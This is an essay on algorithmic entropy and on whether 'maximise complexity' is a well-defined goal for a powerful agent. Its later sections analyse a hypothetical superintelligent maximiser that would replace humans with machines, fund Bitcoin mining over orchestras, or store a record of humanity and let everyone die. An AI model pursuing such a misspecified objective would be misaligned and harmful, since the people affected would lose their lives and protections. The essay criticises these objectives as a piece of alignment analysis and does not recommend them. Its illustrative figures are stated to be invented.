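In 1982 Bennett proposed using the Kolmogorov complexity of a physical state as its entropy. As *Algorithmic independence of initial condition and dynamical law in thermodynamics* (2015) points out, this presupposes a standard way of encoding the state in bits and a sufficiently fine division of phase space. Péter Gács refined the proposal in 1994, and Ebtekar and Hutter build on his version. The algorithmic entropy of a state in cell x is

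S(x) = K(x) + log₂ V(x),

where V(x) is the cell's volume. The first term is the information needed to name the cell, and the second is the information still missing about the exact state inside it.

As the cells shrink, K replaces the volume term as the main part of S. Specifying one of Boltzmann's macrostates by a hundred quantities, each to a dozen significant figures, takes a few thousand bits. This is negligible next to the volume term, so S is practically the Boltzmann entropy. If one instead rounds the position and momentum of every particle to high precision, the cells are tiny and equal in size, and K makes up nearly all of S.

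With tiny cells, nobody has to choose macroscopic variables. Let B be any set of cells that contains x. The two-part descriptions behind sophistication show that, up to a constant,

K(x) ≤ K(B) + log₂ |B|.

For most members of an easily described set, the two sides are nearly equal. Ebtekar and Hutter's example is a bookshelf, where B might be all the arrangements consistent with how the owner sorts the books. But the inequality holds for every B, so K is no larger than the length of the description based on any macrostate an observer proposes, apart from the constant. The same reasoning covers ensembles, with log₂(1/p) in place of log₂ |B|, where p is the probability that the ensemble gives to x. In effect, K is a minimum over all the macrostates and ensembles that a program can describe, with the length of each description included in the total.

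Counting the bits needed to describe the macrostate removes the order in Rovelli's box. Judged by its yellow balls, a random arrangement of 1,000 balls seems to have only 500 bits of entropy. But K(x) is about 1,000, so the inequality requires a description of the macrostate to take at least 500 bits, and a plain list of the yellow balls takes about 995. Each bit by which a tailor-made coarse-graining lowers the entropy of a random state adds at least one bit to the description of the coarse-graining, which is a sharper form of Matusch's point.

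A computer memory that holds the first trillion binary digits of pi can have the same temperature and pressure as one that holds the results of a trillion coin tosses. An observer who uses only those quantities puts both memories in the same macrostate and gives them the same entropy. An observer who knows the exact contents of each uses an ensemble with only one member for each memory, and gives both an entropy of zero. The algorithmic entropy is a few hundred bits for the first memory and about a trillion bits for the second.

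An engineer could confirm the difference by extracting work. For the digits of pi, the procedure has three steps:

1. Run the short program for pi in blank memory, producing a second copy of the digits and a record of the computation.
2. Use the second copy to cancel the original, digit by digit, which leaves a trillion zeros.
3. Run the program backwards, which turns the second copy and the record into blank memory again.

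All three steps are reversible, so in principle they produce no heat. Letting each zero become random can then turn heat from the surroundings into up to kT ln 2 of work, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At 300 K, the trillion zeros can yield up to 2.9 billionths of a joule.

The coin tosses yield nothing, because the engineer needs a copy to cancel them and no short program can produce one. If a copy already exists in another memory or in someone's head, using it to clear the first memory still leaves a trillion random bits in the copy. Ebtekar and Hutter count this as an advantage of their approach, since it treats knowledge as something a physical object has to store.

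More generally, they define the free energy of a single state as its energy minus K(x) times kT ln 2. Apart from a constant, the probability that a system does more work than the fall in its free energy plus kT ln(1/δ) is less than δ. If δ is one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰, the extra term at room temperature is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules. An ensemble gives only an average, as in their example of a robot that tosses a hidden coin to decide whether to drain its battery. The ensemble entropy implies that the battery can do about half a charge's worth of work, when the battery actually holds either a full charge or none. The algorithmic entropy of the battery's actual state gives the correct amount in both cases.

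K is uncomputable, so no program can certify that a particular state has high entropy. Ebtekar and Hutter argue that a second law requires this limit. If a computable quantity could certify high entropy, a short program could search for a certified state and print it. The same program could then erase the state reversibly, as with pi, and the certified entropy would vanish without any heat to compensate.

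### What the definition leaves open

The partition is still a choice, but a much less troublesome one than before. Halving the width of every cell in each of the 6N directions of phase space, where N is the number of particles, adds at most about 6N bits to the description needed to pick out a cell. It also lowers the volume term by exactly 6N bits. For most states the two changes cancel, so an ordinary gas has the same entropy over a wide range of cell sizes. Quantum theory also suggests a smallest cell volume, set by Planck's constant.

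The entropy still depends on what the cells record. When two kinds of argon mix, for example, it rises only if the cells record each atom's kind. The best case for saying that physics fixes the partition is to require the cells to record every difference that physics allows, but in quantum mechanics there is no single most detailed list of differences. Šafránek and colleagues explain that two quantum measurements generally can't be merged into one, that the entropy depends on their order, and that an early measurement can destroy information that a later one would have found. Ebtekar and Hutter's theory is classical, and they describe the quantum version as wide open.

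Their proofs also assume the memoryless condition. They use large cells for heat reservoirs and tiny ones for everything else, so someone has to decide which systems count as reservoirs. Even then, the second law they derive holds only with high probability. Epstein (2023), in *Uniform Tests and Algorithmic Thermodynamic Entropy*, proves that a closely related entropy must sometimes dip, and that a dip of n bits takes up at most about 2⁻ⁿ of the time.

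The work one can get from a state also depends on the machines available. A universal computer can extract work from a tape holding the digits of pi, but a simpler engine may not be able to. Merhav (2026), in *Universal Work Extraction from Individual Sequences by Finite–State Information Engines*, studies engines that have a fixed number of internal states and process a tape in segments. He proves that the most work they can extract per digit of a binary tape, in the long run, is kT times the difference between ln 2 and an entropy computed from how often each block of digits occurs, not from K.

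The Thue–Morse sequence, which begins 0110100110010110, shows how the work extracted from a tape depends on the engine. Zeros and ones are equally common, so an engine that exploits only their frequencies extracts nothing. If the sequence is cut into pairs, only 01 and 10 occur, which lets an engine extract up to 0.347 kT per digit. If it is cut into fours, only 0110 and 1001 occur, which raises the limit to 0.520 kT. Engines that exploit ever longer blocks approach the maximum of 0.693 kT. Merhav also calculated that an engine designed without knowledge of the tape would extract 0.107 kT per digit from the pairs with segments of 16 digits, and 0.307 kT with segments of 256.

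A sequence can even be useless to all such engines but excellent fuel for a computer. One example is the binary numbers 1, 10, 11, 100, 101 and so on, written in a single row. A very short program prints this sequence, so its K is tiny. But in the long run every block of digits occurs as often as every other block of the same length, so by Merhav's formula no engine of his type can get any work per digit from it, even if the designer knows the whole sequence. K measures the fuel available to an unlimited computer. It is the natural end point of the series, since such a computer can do whatever the others can, but no actual agent has one.

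### Twelve gibibytes

Ebtekar and Hutter argue that the choice of universal computer changes entropy too little to notice when measuring heat in a macroscopic system. One bit of entropy is 9.57 × 10⁻²⁴ J/K. Even if an interpreter from either of two computers to the other took 12 GiB, or about 10¹¹ bits, far more than any practical interpreter they know of, the entropies defined by the two computers would differ by less than 10⁻¹² J/K for every system.

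For ranking structures, the same shift is enormous. At two bits per letter, a human genome takes about six billion bits, so 12 GiB would hold sixteen of them. Two computers whose complexity values differ by that much could rank a genome and a blank tape in opposite orders. The estimate is deliberately generous, and the shift between ordinary programming languages is far smaller. But a few dozen bits can drastically change the measures meant to separate structure from noise.

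Thermal entropy is so large that the choice of reference machine makes a negligible difference to the total, but so do most other things. Completely scrambling a digital library of ten million one-megabyte books would raise entropy by less than 10⁻⁹ J/K. Melting a gram of ice in a room at 20 °C raises the entropy of the ice and the room together by about 0.08 J/K, about as much as scrambling a hundred million such libraries. An agent that valued algorithmic negentropy would save the ice rather than the library. Among disks of the same size, it would rank one full of zeros above one full of novels, because zeros compress better. So the quantity that physics comes closest to making independent of the observer is one that books and genomes barely affect.

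Ebtekar and Hutter treat logical depth as a separate quantity and expect it to be highest at intermediate times, after structure has accumulated and before everything reaches equilibrium.

Their most interesting suggestion is that the laws of nature may determine which strings are simple by limiting the choice of machine. A realistic computer, they say, should have a microscopic control head that moves along very long tapes. Such a head is too small to hold arbitrary data that would make chosen strings simple. They hope to make this argument rigorous. As it stands, it excludes V, the machine with a random string built in, because that string wouldn't fit in the head. But it doesn't exclude Z, which needs a long run of zeros before any ordinary program, and neither does the test of short descriptions. The head would therefore have to meet a further requirement, such as efficiency at running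 other machines' programs, and someone would have to show that physics imposes it.

In later work, two of the same people seem less inclined to look for an absolute standard. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, observe that any set of preferences can be described as a preference for simplicity in a suitable language. They propose measuring how accessible information is from an agent's vantage point, meaning everything the agent already has. *Hamlet* is long when spelled out, shorter as a compressed file for a reader with the right software, and only a few words for someone who knows the play by heart. They still think that the laws of physics make certain basic computations accessible, but beyond these, accessibility depends on the agent and what it has stored.

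### Whether different minds find the same summaries

Physics might fix the coarse-graining less directly, by leading every capable mind to the same one. John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, has proposed this as the natural abstraction hypothesis. Most details of a physical system affect only what is close by. The exact paths of the molecules in one corner of a room make no usable difference on the other side, but their temperature does. Any mind that has to predict distant things with limited resources should therefore keep the same short summaries and discard the rest.

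A summary of a system with two parts, X and Y, separates the parts if, once you know the summary, X gives you no further information about Y. A summary is redundant if you can work it out from either part alone. Suppose a bent coin is tossed 20,000 times, and X and Y are the first and second halves of the record. The coin's bias separates the halves, since the tosses are independent once you know it. The bias is also very nearly redundant, because 10,000 tosses are enough to estimate it closely.

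Suppose Alice's summary separates the parts and Bob's is redundant. If Alice's summary is held fixed, X and Y vary independently, so the value of Bob's summary worked out from X is independent of the value worked out from Y. But these two values must always be equal, which is possible only if neither varies. Alice's summary therefore determines Bob's. If both summaries have both properties, each determines the other, so they contain the same information.

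This is a mathematical reason to expect agreement, and it makes no reference to human interests. Schulman and Gaveau's magnet is a small example from physics, since a program with no built-in concept of magnetisation still sorted the states by it. But the theorem applies only if Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities, which minds with different histories may not do, as the *Hamlet* example suggests. They must also divide the system into the same parts, and a suitable summary has to exist. For a row of fair, independent coins, the halves share no information, so the only summary that meets both conditions is an empty one, and the theorem doesn't determine whether to group the sequences by total heads or by heads in each half.

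The result covers information that several parts of a system share, such as a coin's bias, which leaves a trace in every stretch of the record of flips. But much of what people call complex is found in only one place. The plot of an unpublished novel, for example, is in a single manuscript, and a mind that kept only information reflected in distant things would discard it.

Even if minds converged completely on the same concepts, they could still rank objects differently. The designer and the dry cleaner both understand patterns and stains, but they rank the two ties in opposite orders.

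## The argument that a complexity goal is underdetermined

The designer and the dry cleaner can each work out a definite complexity for a tie, but neither number has a better claim to be the one worth maximising. An agent that has to choose between whole futures faces the same difficulty, which can be stated as an argument:

1. A maximand has to rank the futures that an agent can choose between.
2. Every exact measure of complexity needs at least one free parameter.
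3. Different admissible settings of these parameters rank the futures differently.
4. Nothing in the idea of complexity selects one setting.
5. So "maximise complexity" names a family of goals, and someone who adopts it hasn't yet chosen one.

Premise 1 is nearly a definition, but it requires less than it seems to. An agent that knows what each option would lead to only has to find the best one, so it doesn't matter if settings rank the other options differently.

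Premise 2 generalises from the measures proposed so far, and a single counterexample would refute it. Standish (2008), in *Concept and Definition of Complexity*, finds that even the crudest measures need the observer to make a choice. Counting parts makes a car more complex than a bicycle, but it makes a heap of sand more complex than either. Counting only distinct parts solves the problem with the sand, but gives a shopping list the same score as a play by Shakespeare if both use all 26 letters. In each case, someone also has to decide what a part is.

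Premise 3 depends heavily on what "admissible" means. If every formally possible setting counts, the premise is trivially true, because someone can always build a string into the reference machine. If only settings that favour a particular future count, the premise is false, but then the preference for that future determines the result. A reasonable middle course is to admit a setting if someone could adopt it for a reason other than wanting a certain future to rank highest. This excludes V, the machine with a random string built in, but allows both serial and parallel machines.

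### Four futures

Suppose an agent can turn a planet into any one of these:

- a uniform crystal, with one pattern of atoms repeated throughout
- thermal noise, a hot gas in equilibrium
- a living civilisation, with its cities, forests and libraries
- a planet of identical computers, all working on one long calculation in which each step needs the result of the step before

The same survey encodes each future as a string of 10^15 bits. The numbers below are invented, but they match how each measure behaves.

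The crystal's record has a Kolmogorov complexity, K, of about 100 bits, and the noise record can't be compressed at all. The civilisation's record compresses to 10^13 bits. The computers' record compresses to 10^9 bits, because their design and starting program are enough to recreate the rest.

For sophistication, suppose that a very general model covers the civilisation once the slack passes 200 bits, and another covers the computers once it passes 400. For logical depth, suppose the civilisation contains 10^10 independent lines of development, each 10^20 steps long, while the calculation is 10^25 steps long and has no shortcut. These depths assume that the program is given the present as input. A program that starts from nothing must also simulate the history that led to the people who built the cities or the computers, which takes 10^100 steps.

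For effective complexity, the table includes a biologist who counts only the regularities of living things, a mathematician who counts only regularities relevant to the computers' problem, and an archivist who wants to keep every detail.

| Measure and setting | Crystal | Noise | Civilisation | Computers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K, in any ordinary programming language | 100 | 10^15 | 10^13 | 10^9 |
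| Sophistication, slack of 100 bits | 100 | 100 | 10^11 | 10^8 |
| Sophistication, slack of 300 bits | 100 | 100 | 100 | 10^8 |
| Sophistication, slack of 500 bits | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Depth on a serial machine | 10^15 | 10^15 | 10^30 | 10^25 |
| Depth on a parallel machine | small | small | 10^20 | 10^25 |
| Depth on a serial machine, from nothing | 10^15 | 10^15 | 10^100 | 10^100 |
| Effective complexity, no judge | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
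| Effective complexity, biologist | 100 | 100 | 10^12 | 100 |
| Effective complexity, mathematician | 100 | 100 | 10^4 | 10^6 |
| Effective complexity, archivist | 100 | 10^15 | 10^13 | 10^9 |

The next table shows which future wins each comparison. A name on its own means that future wins under every setting in the first table. "Flips" means each future wins under at least one setting. A tie means the scores are so close that the order may depend on the reference machine.

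| Comparison | K | Sophistication | Logical depth | Effective complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crystal and noise | Noise | Tie | Tie | Noise or tie |
| Crystal and civilisation | Civilisation | Civilisation or tie | Civilisation | Civilisation or tie |
| Crystal and computers | Computers | Computers or tie | Computers | Computers or tie |
| Noise and civilisation | Noise | Civilisation or tie | Civilisation | Flips |
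| Noise and computers | Noise | Computers or tie | Computers | Flips |
| Civilisation and computers | Civilisation | Flips | Flips | Flips |

The only result that holds in every column is that the crystal never ranks first, and even that depends on which measures the table includes. If complexity means negentropy and the observer uses ordinary thermal quantities, a cold crystal ranks first and the noise last.

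K gives the same order in every ordinary language, because the gaps between the four futures are far larger than the 2c rule requires. But that order puts a civilisation below a hot gas. The order could also change if the survey changed. If the survey recorded every molecule, heat would dominate all four records, and whether the civilisation ranked above the computers would depend mainly on which planet was warmer and what it was made of. If the survey blurred everything enough, the gas would look uniform and fall below the civilisation, much as fully mixed coffee looks simple after smoothing.

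Every measure designed not to rank noise highest also reverses its ranking of the civilisation and the computers. This happens because the invariance theorem limits changes only in the length of the shortest description. To rank a city above a gas, a measure has to count something other than that length, which requires a further choice, such as the slack, the kind of machine, the starting point or the judge. That choice can reverse a large gap.

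Some notions of complexity are qualitative. *Criteria for Conceptual and Operational Notions of Complexity* (Chu, 2008) describes one from the biologist Robert Rosen, who called a system complex if no finite formalism can model all of its aspects. Rosen held that living systems meet this condition and that computer simulations can't. On his view, the civilisation contains complex things and the computers contain none, however long they run. Chu notes that other researchers count simulations of interacting, adapting agents among their standard examples of complex systems, and that critics dispute Rosen's argument about simulations. One critic, Standish, thinks Rosen was wrong to require models to be perfect instead of merely good. So the qualitative notions also conflict on the comparison that the three measures can't settle.

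### Whether the idea of complexity selects a setting

Premise 4 might fail if some ways of describing the world were better than others, regardless of who uses them. The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the best-known reason to doubt that any are. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Nelson Goodman*, his "grue" paradox shows that we can't learn from experience without first separating the predicates we may project onto new cases from those we may not.

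A thing is grue if someone examines it before 2100 and it is green, or if nobody examines it before 2100 and it is blue. Bleen is the same with the colours exchanged. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. Past observations therefore fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the first implies that emeralds nobody examines before 2100 are green, and the second implies that they are blue.

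Whether green or grue seems simpler depends on the words a person starts with. English speakers need a date to define grue. Someone who grew up with the words "grue" and "bleen" would instead need a date to define green, as "grue if examined before 2100, and otherwise bleen".

Now suppose a survey lists a million green emeralds in the order people examine them, with half examined before the date. In English, the record is "green" a million times. In the other vocabulary, it is "grue" 500,000 times and then "bleen" 500,000 times. A record of 500,000 green emeralds followed by 500,000 blue ones is uniform in the other vocabulary and changes halfway in English. The difference in K is small, since a short program can translate between the two vocabularies. But a vocabulary with a separate switching rule for every object could make almost any record look uniform, and the translation program would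 then need as many bits as the rules.

The philosopher David Lewis met an extreme form of this problem while trying to say what a law of nature is. On his best-system account, the laws are the regularities in whichever true description of the world best balances simplicity against information. *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (Lewis, 1983) points out that for any description S, however long, we can invent a predicate F that applies to everything in worlds where S is true and to nothing in other worlds. The single axiom "everything is F" then implies all of S, so F makes S simple just as V made a random string simple. If the vocabulary may include such predicates, every truth about the world follows from one short sentence, and every regularity is a law.

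Lewis's remedy is to let the axioms mention only perfectly natural properties. These are the properties physicists try to discover, such as the colours of quarks (a kind of charge, unrelated to ordinary colour). Other properties can be natural to a lesser degree. Being green, for example, is more natural than being grue. Lewis insists that we don't stipulate this ranking. If he is right, some vocabularies are objectively better than others, and premise 4 is too strong.

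Many philosophers find such properties mysterious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Natural Properties* describes sceptics who think that ranking properties in this way projects contingent human concerns onto the world. Wheeler (2016), in *Simplicity, Language-Dependency and the Best System Account of Laws*, reports an objection by Bas van Fraassen. Suppose scientists had the best system in natural terms, and a newcomer then found a simpler and more informative one in other terms. Scientists would welcome it, and they could not tell from their practice that they had lost the true laws.

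Even if we accept natural properties, they help a complexity maximiser less than they help a theorist of laws. A vocabulary of masses, charges and positions would describe the four futures particle by particle, and heat would take up almost all of that description. "Species", "novel" and "theorem" would not be in the basic vocabulary. We could admit less natural properties as well, but then someone has to decide how unnatural a property can be and still count.

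Choosing a vocabulary also leaves other choices open. Eddon and Meacham, in *No Work for a Theory of Universals*, distinguish which language a system should use from how to score the system once the language is fixed. For example, someone has to decide whether "if … then" adds more complexity to a sentence than "not" does. Lewis conceded that even with natural properties, defining simplicity was still an unsolved problem, though no longer an insoluble one. A complexity goal likewise requires choosing the slack, the starting point and the judge, and a natural vocabulary doesn't settle any of these choices.

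Wheeler tries to do without natural properties by treating a simple theory as one that compresses the data well. He says the invariance theorem isn't enough for this, because a language that contains F may still compress the world best. He proposes that scientists each use their own standard to compare theories. Suppose scientist A's theory reproduces A's data in 10,000 bits. Scientist B's theory takes 7,000 bits in B's language, and a program that translates its output into A's terms takes 2,000. The total is 9,000 bits, so A has to accept that B's theory is better by A's own standard. Nobody can write such a translator for F, which explains why scientists ignore it.

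This procedure works because A's data stay fixed, and every competing theory has to reproduce them. Two agents that maximise different measures of complexity have no such shared target. An agent that measures serial depth can use a translator to calculate the parallel depth of any future, but this gives it no reason to prefer futures with greater parallel depth.

Chu argues that no criterion could pick out the right measure of complexity. Such a criterion would have to contain the true notion of complexity, so we would need another criterion to check it, and so on without end. This regress threatens every concept, so it can't fully explain the problem with complexity. Chu observes that biologists can test a definition of life because they broadly agree on which things are alive, and can reject a definition that gets a clear case wrong. Such agreement stops the regress, but Chu thinks that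 people agree only on trivial rankings of complexity, such as that a cat is more complex than a screwdriver.

Like the cat and the screwdriver, the crystal and the civilisation are an easy case, and perhaps so are the gas and the civilisation. The idea of complexity therefore has some content, and it counts against maximising K. But a weaker fourth premise is enough for the argument: the idea of complexity doesn't narrow the settings down to a group that agree on the best future. The settings that disagree about how the civilisation compares with the computers all pass the easy tests, which supports this premise.

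### Replies and their costs

A defender of the goal can keep only the rankings that hold under every admissible setting. This gives a partial order, which ranks some pairs of futures and leaves others unranked. Lewis hoped for something similar in his own case. Eddon and Meacham quote a later paper in which he supposes that, "if nature is kind", one system will be so far ahead that it wins under any reasonable standards. If nature is unkind, one option they discuss is to conclude that there are no laws.

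The reply works better for rankings than for laws. When several systems tie, Lewis earlier suggested keeping the axioms they share, but Wheeler notes that systems in different languages may share none. Rankings don't have this problem, because every setting ranks the same futures.

But a partial order gives little guidance. Among the four futures, it could rule out the crystal and leave the agent free to choose any of the other three. It can also let an agent reach a worse future than the one it started with, through steps that each seem permissible. Suppose an agent judges by serial and parallel depth and has to choose among these futures.

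| Future | Serial depth | Parallel depth |
|---|---|---|
| Civilisation | 10^30 | 10^20 |
| Computers | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| Smaller civilisation | 10^29 | 10^19 |

The agent may replace the civilisation with the computers, because neither is better on both measures. It may then replace the computers with the smaller civilisation for the same reason, which leaves it with a future worse than its starting point on both measures. An agent that remembers its earlier options can refuse the second step, but it then needs a rule that the partial order doesn't contain.

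Averaging over the settings would rank every future, but the settings need weights. For the top two rows of the table, the average of the two depths favours the civilisation, at about 5 × 10^29 steps against 10^25. If the agent averages the logarithms instead, both futures score exactly 25, and any extra weight on either setting decides between them. Averaging across different measures also requires deciding how many steps of depth are worth one bit of sophistication. Müller tried to derive weights for reference machines from a random walk over all machines, but the walk yields none.

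People could also pick one setting by convention. Standish thinks we shouldn't despair of defining complexity, because its meaning can be exact within a given application once the people involved agree on how to classify things. This is fair for a scientist, who can choose a convention the way engineers choose metres or feet, without changing the length of the bridge. But a convention about what to maximise changes which future the agent brings about.

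Eddon and Meacham's discussion of laws shows two ways the convention can go wrong. If "complexity" means whatever each speaker's own standards measure, then two agents who both promise to maximise it don't contradict each other, any more than two people who say "I am at the North Pole" and "I am in Massachusetts", even though their plans for the planet conflict. If it instead means complexity by our present standards, then people a thousand years from now who know far more than we do are likely to get the answer wrong whenever they use their own standards. Lewis once favoured fixing present standards for laws, but later called this a "cosmetic remedy only". Appealing to a convention is a worse reply for someone who thinks that complexity is good in itself, since an agreement among people can't make one kind of structure intrinsically better than another.

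Chu recommends that biologists leave complexity as an informal idea and instead study related quantities they can measure, such as the number of functional parts in an organism or how deeply its parts nest within one another. Biologists can report these quantities without combining them, but a maximiser has to trade them off against one another, so it again needs weights.

The best reply may be that theories of welfare have free parameters too. Ten billion people at welfare level 5 have more total welfare than one billion at level 8, but a lower average, so a theory has to specify which to maximise. It also has to specify how to compare one person's pain with another's pleasure, and how much welfare a chicken or a computer could have. If these gaps don't make "maximise welfare" meaningless, similar gaps don't make "maximise complexity" meaningless either.

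That is true, so the argument doesn't show that complexity is a uniquely defective goal. It supports the conclusion that both phrases name families of goals. But theories of welfare agree with one another much more than measures of complexity do. They generally rank a planet of thriving people above one of people in agony, and none of the usual ones gives any value to a gas. They might disagree about the planet of computers, but much of that disagreement would be about whether the computers feel anything, which is a question of fact. People can also say when their lives are going badly, and a theory of welfare has to take account of what they say. The comparison also creates a problem for defenders such as Vidal and Delahaye, because they chose a syntactic measure to escape the vagueness of earlier foundations for ethics.

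### What a strong maximiser does with small differences

In ordinary cases, the choice of measure may hardly matter. Standish cites work by John Tyler Bonner and Daniel McShea, who argue that organism size, the number of cell types and similar quantities trend the same way wherever data exist for the same organisms. Someone choosing between two natural habitats might well choose the same one whichever of these measures they used.

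This agreement holds for organisms that evolution has produced, but a strong maximiser would not confine itself to those. Chu describes a measure by Christoph Adami and colleagues of how much information organisms have about their environment. In practice they estimate it from how similar the genomes in a population are, and the estimate is highest when all the genomes are identical. An agent that maximised the estimate would fill the world with clones. Standish reports that his coding scheme for networks gives the highest complexity to a network in which everything connects to everything else. An ecologist who applied the scheme to real food webs would never encounter such a network, but a maximiser would build one.

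Two settings that differ only slightly can lead to very different worlds. Suppose that two judges both value biological and mathematical structure. One gives biology 51% of the weight and mathematics 49%, and the other reverses the weights. Both judges prefer a world with 30 units of each structure to a world with 20 units of each. But if each judge directs an agent that can divide 100 units of resources freely, with each unit producing one unit of either structure, the first judge's agent puts all 100 units into biology and the second's puts all 100 into mathematics. The purely mathematical world contains nothing alive, yet it scores 49 by the first judge's measure, only about 4% below the best possible score of 51.

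A difference of two percentage points rarely affects what a weak agent does, because its few options usually differ by more than that. A strong agent can improve every option until only small differences remain, and those differences then determine what it builds.

How extreme the result is depends on how the goal combines the two kinds of structure. In the example, the judges add them. If they multiplied them instead, using the weights as exponents, the agents would divide the resources 51 to 49 and 49 to 51, and the two worlds would be almost the same. Vidal and Delahaye list the product of the components' depths among the quantities one could maximise. A goal based on the product is much less sensitive to the weights, which is a good reason to prefer it to the sum. But someone still has to decide which kinds of structure to multiply, and any kind left out gets no resources.

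## The argument that the choices bring human values back in

People who choose a complexity measure usually check it against things they already care about, and they reject it if it ranks static above a symphony. This is a problem for anyone who recommends complexity as a goal independent of human preferences. If they leave the measure's free parameters unset, they can't use the goal to choose between a civilisation and a planet of computers. If they set the parameters so that forests and symphonies outrank noise, the goal depends partly on humans valuing those things.

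The second half of the dilemma is weaker than it looks, because checking a measure against human reactions doesn't always make the measured quantity depend on humans. The inventor of a thermometer would discard an instrument that read higher in ice water than in boiling water, after noticing the mistake by touch. But temperature doesn't depend on human skin, and once physicists had laws connecting it with pressure, volume and work, they could use thermometers to correct the sense of touch. A complexity goal could become independent of human reactions in the same way if something other than human approval came to support its settings. In two proposals built on logical depth, nothing else supports the settings yet.

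### An ethics fitted to existing values

Vidal and Delahaye's first requirement for a universal ethics is that it justify the values humans already share. They cite research that found every society condemns murder, theft and lying, and values health, friendship and freedom. They also require the ethics to give value to works of art, scientific theories and museums. They argue that logical depth "encompasses and accommodates a wide range of existing values".

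They reject the rivals to logical depth in a similar way. They drop Kolmogorov complexity because it ranks noise highest, which they find intuitively wrong. They drop emergy, the amount of solar energy that went into making a thing, because an aluminium ingot takes a lot of energy to produce but isn't particularly complex. The definition of logical depth is syntactic, as they claim, but their reasons for choosing it are not syntactic. A being that loved noise could calculate logical depth as well as we can, but would have no reason to want more of it.

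Vidal and Delahaye concede that a strict application of their ethics seems to give a genius more value than an average person. They still give all human lives equal value, because people generally assume this and denying it would create serious social and political difficulties. They add that equal rights seem most compatible with democracy and hence with "global social efficiency".

This passage can be read as treating equality either as a human value that overrides the measure, or as a consequence of the imperative to promote whatever increases complexity, since a society of equals produces more art and science than a society of castes. The second reading keeps the theory consistent but makes equality depend on a prediction. Vidal and Delahaye accept this kind of dependence elsewhere. They say that if totalitarian societies turned out to be better at preserving and creating complexity,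 we should prefer them, though they think democracies do better. Equal human rights would be conditional in the same way, and people would lose this protection once machines could produce complexity without them.

Minimalist art is another awkward case, because a nearly blank canvas has little internal structure. Vidal and Delahaye suggest that its depth may lie in the new relations it establishes with the world. That may be right, but it adds structure by counting those relations as part of the object. A pebble on a beach also has relations to the world, and Vidal and Delahaye widen the boundary for the canvas because people value it.

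Their example of the Bitcoin blockchain, the shared ledger of payments in that currency, goes the other way. They cite its great logical depth as a concrete link between depth and intrinsic value. Computers have made well over 10^28 attempts at a deliberately tedious calculation to extend this ledger, which stores the successful results. If a composer's brain performs 10^15 operations per second, a symphony that takes a year of uninterrupted work requires about 3 × 10^22 steps. On a serial machine, with a small slack and a starting point just before either existed, the ledger is at least 300,000 times as deep as the symphony.

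An agent that maximised this quantity would fund Bitcoin mining before orchestras. Someone could narrow the gap between the ledger's score and the symphony's by measuring depth on a parallel machine, where many processors share the search. But if their only reason for switching machines is that they think the symphony should score higher, they are using the symphony's value to choose the measure.

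### Five ways to add up a world

Vidal and Delahaye describe five goals that add up complexity in different ways: global (the depth of everything taken together), additive (the sum), egalitarian (the lowest depth), elitist (the highest) and Nashian (the product, after the mathematician John Nash). They say that each goal has arguments in its favour, that the goals reflect different political and ethical choices, and that choosing between them requires an applied ethics.

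The choice matters a great deal to the question of replacing humanity. Suppose one world contains eight people, each with a depth of 10, but their combined depth is only 30 because they share much of their history. Another world contains two identical machines, each with a depth of 35, and their combined depth is also about 35.

| Goal | Eight people | Two machines | Preferred world |
|---|---|---|---|
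| Global | 30 | 35 | Machines |
| Additive | 80 | 70 | People |
| Egalitarian | 10 | 35 | Machines |
| Elitist | 10 | 35 | Machines |
| Nashian | 100,000,000 | 1,225 | People |

The result in the last row depends on the unit of depth. If we measure depth in units a hundred times as large, each person has a depth of 0.1 and each machine 0.35. The product is then 0.00000001 for the people and about 0.12 for the machines, so the machines score higher. A ranking by product is independent of the unit only if the worlds have the same number of components, and replacing humanity would almost certainly change that number.

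If we count each civilisation as a single component, all five goals reduce to comparing 30 with 35, and the machines win again. We naturally treat each person as a unit, but nothing in a string of bits singles out a person over a cell or a country. The unit is easier to choose in theories of welfare, because a being that can feel pleasure and pain is an obvious candidate.

Even Vidal and Delahaye's advice depends on changing the rule between cases. Their special concern for the last copy of a book follows from the global goal but not from the additive goal, which counts every copy in full.

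The global goal gives little weight to what a person has in common with others, including most of their genes and much of their culture. Under this goal, killing one person would count as destroying only the depth of what was unique to them. The additive goal protects individuals much better. So Vidal and Delahaye need the global goal for books and something closer to the additive goal for people. The obvious reason is that we think of copies of a book as interchangeable and of people as irreplaceable.

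### Depth relative to human history

The other proposal set out to protect humans. According to MIRI (2014), a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, the philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed his book *Superintelligence* at UC Berkeley in September of that year. Someone in the audience then asked on the LessWrong forum what goal one could give an all-powerful machine, or "supercontroller", so that human history would continue. The suggested answer was to maximise

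f(u) = D(u/h) / D(u).

Here u is a description of the universe at some future time, h is a description of humanity so far, and D(u) is the logical depth of u. D(u/h) is the depth of u for a program that receives h as input.

The writer wanted f to penalise futures that ignore human history, but it rewards them. If a future makes no use of h, knowing h doesn't help to compute it, so D(u/h) equals D(u) and f reaches its maximum of 1. During the discussion, the writer noticed that something was wrong with the formula. *Depth-based supercontroller objectives, take 2* replaces it with

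g(u) = D(u) − D(u/h),

which measures how much computing time a knowledge of humanity saves. The table applies both formulas to four futures, on the assumption that human history so far has a depth of 100 units.

| Future | D(u) | D(u/h) | f | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human history continues | 150 | 50 | 0.33 | 100 |
| A complete record of the present, with nobody alive | 100 | about 0 | about 0 | 100 |
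| The same record, scrambled over and over by a fixed rule | 150 | 50 | 0.33 | 100 |
| Machines that make no use of human history | 150 | 150 | 1 | 0 |

The new formula ranks the last future lowest, as the writer intended, but gives the other three the same score. Any computation that starts from h adds the same amount to both terms, so it cancels out. Since one way to compute u is to compute h and then continue, g can't be much greater than the depth of h. A supercontroller could therefore maximize g by storing a full description of humanity on a disk and letting everyone die.

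A commenter on the second post saw a similar problem and predicted that g would lead to the scrambled record. The commenter compared this to key-stretching, which protects passwords by running them through a scrambling function many times. The writer replied that filling the universe with copies of one scrambled result would limit the universe's depth, so this couldn't be the maximum. But g has a limit in any case, and the scrambled record reaches it.

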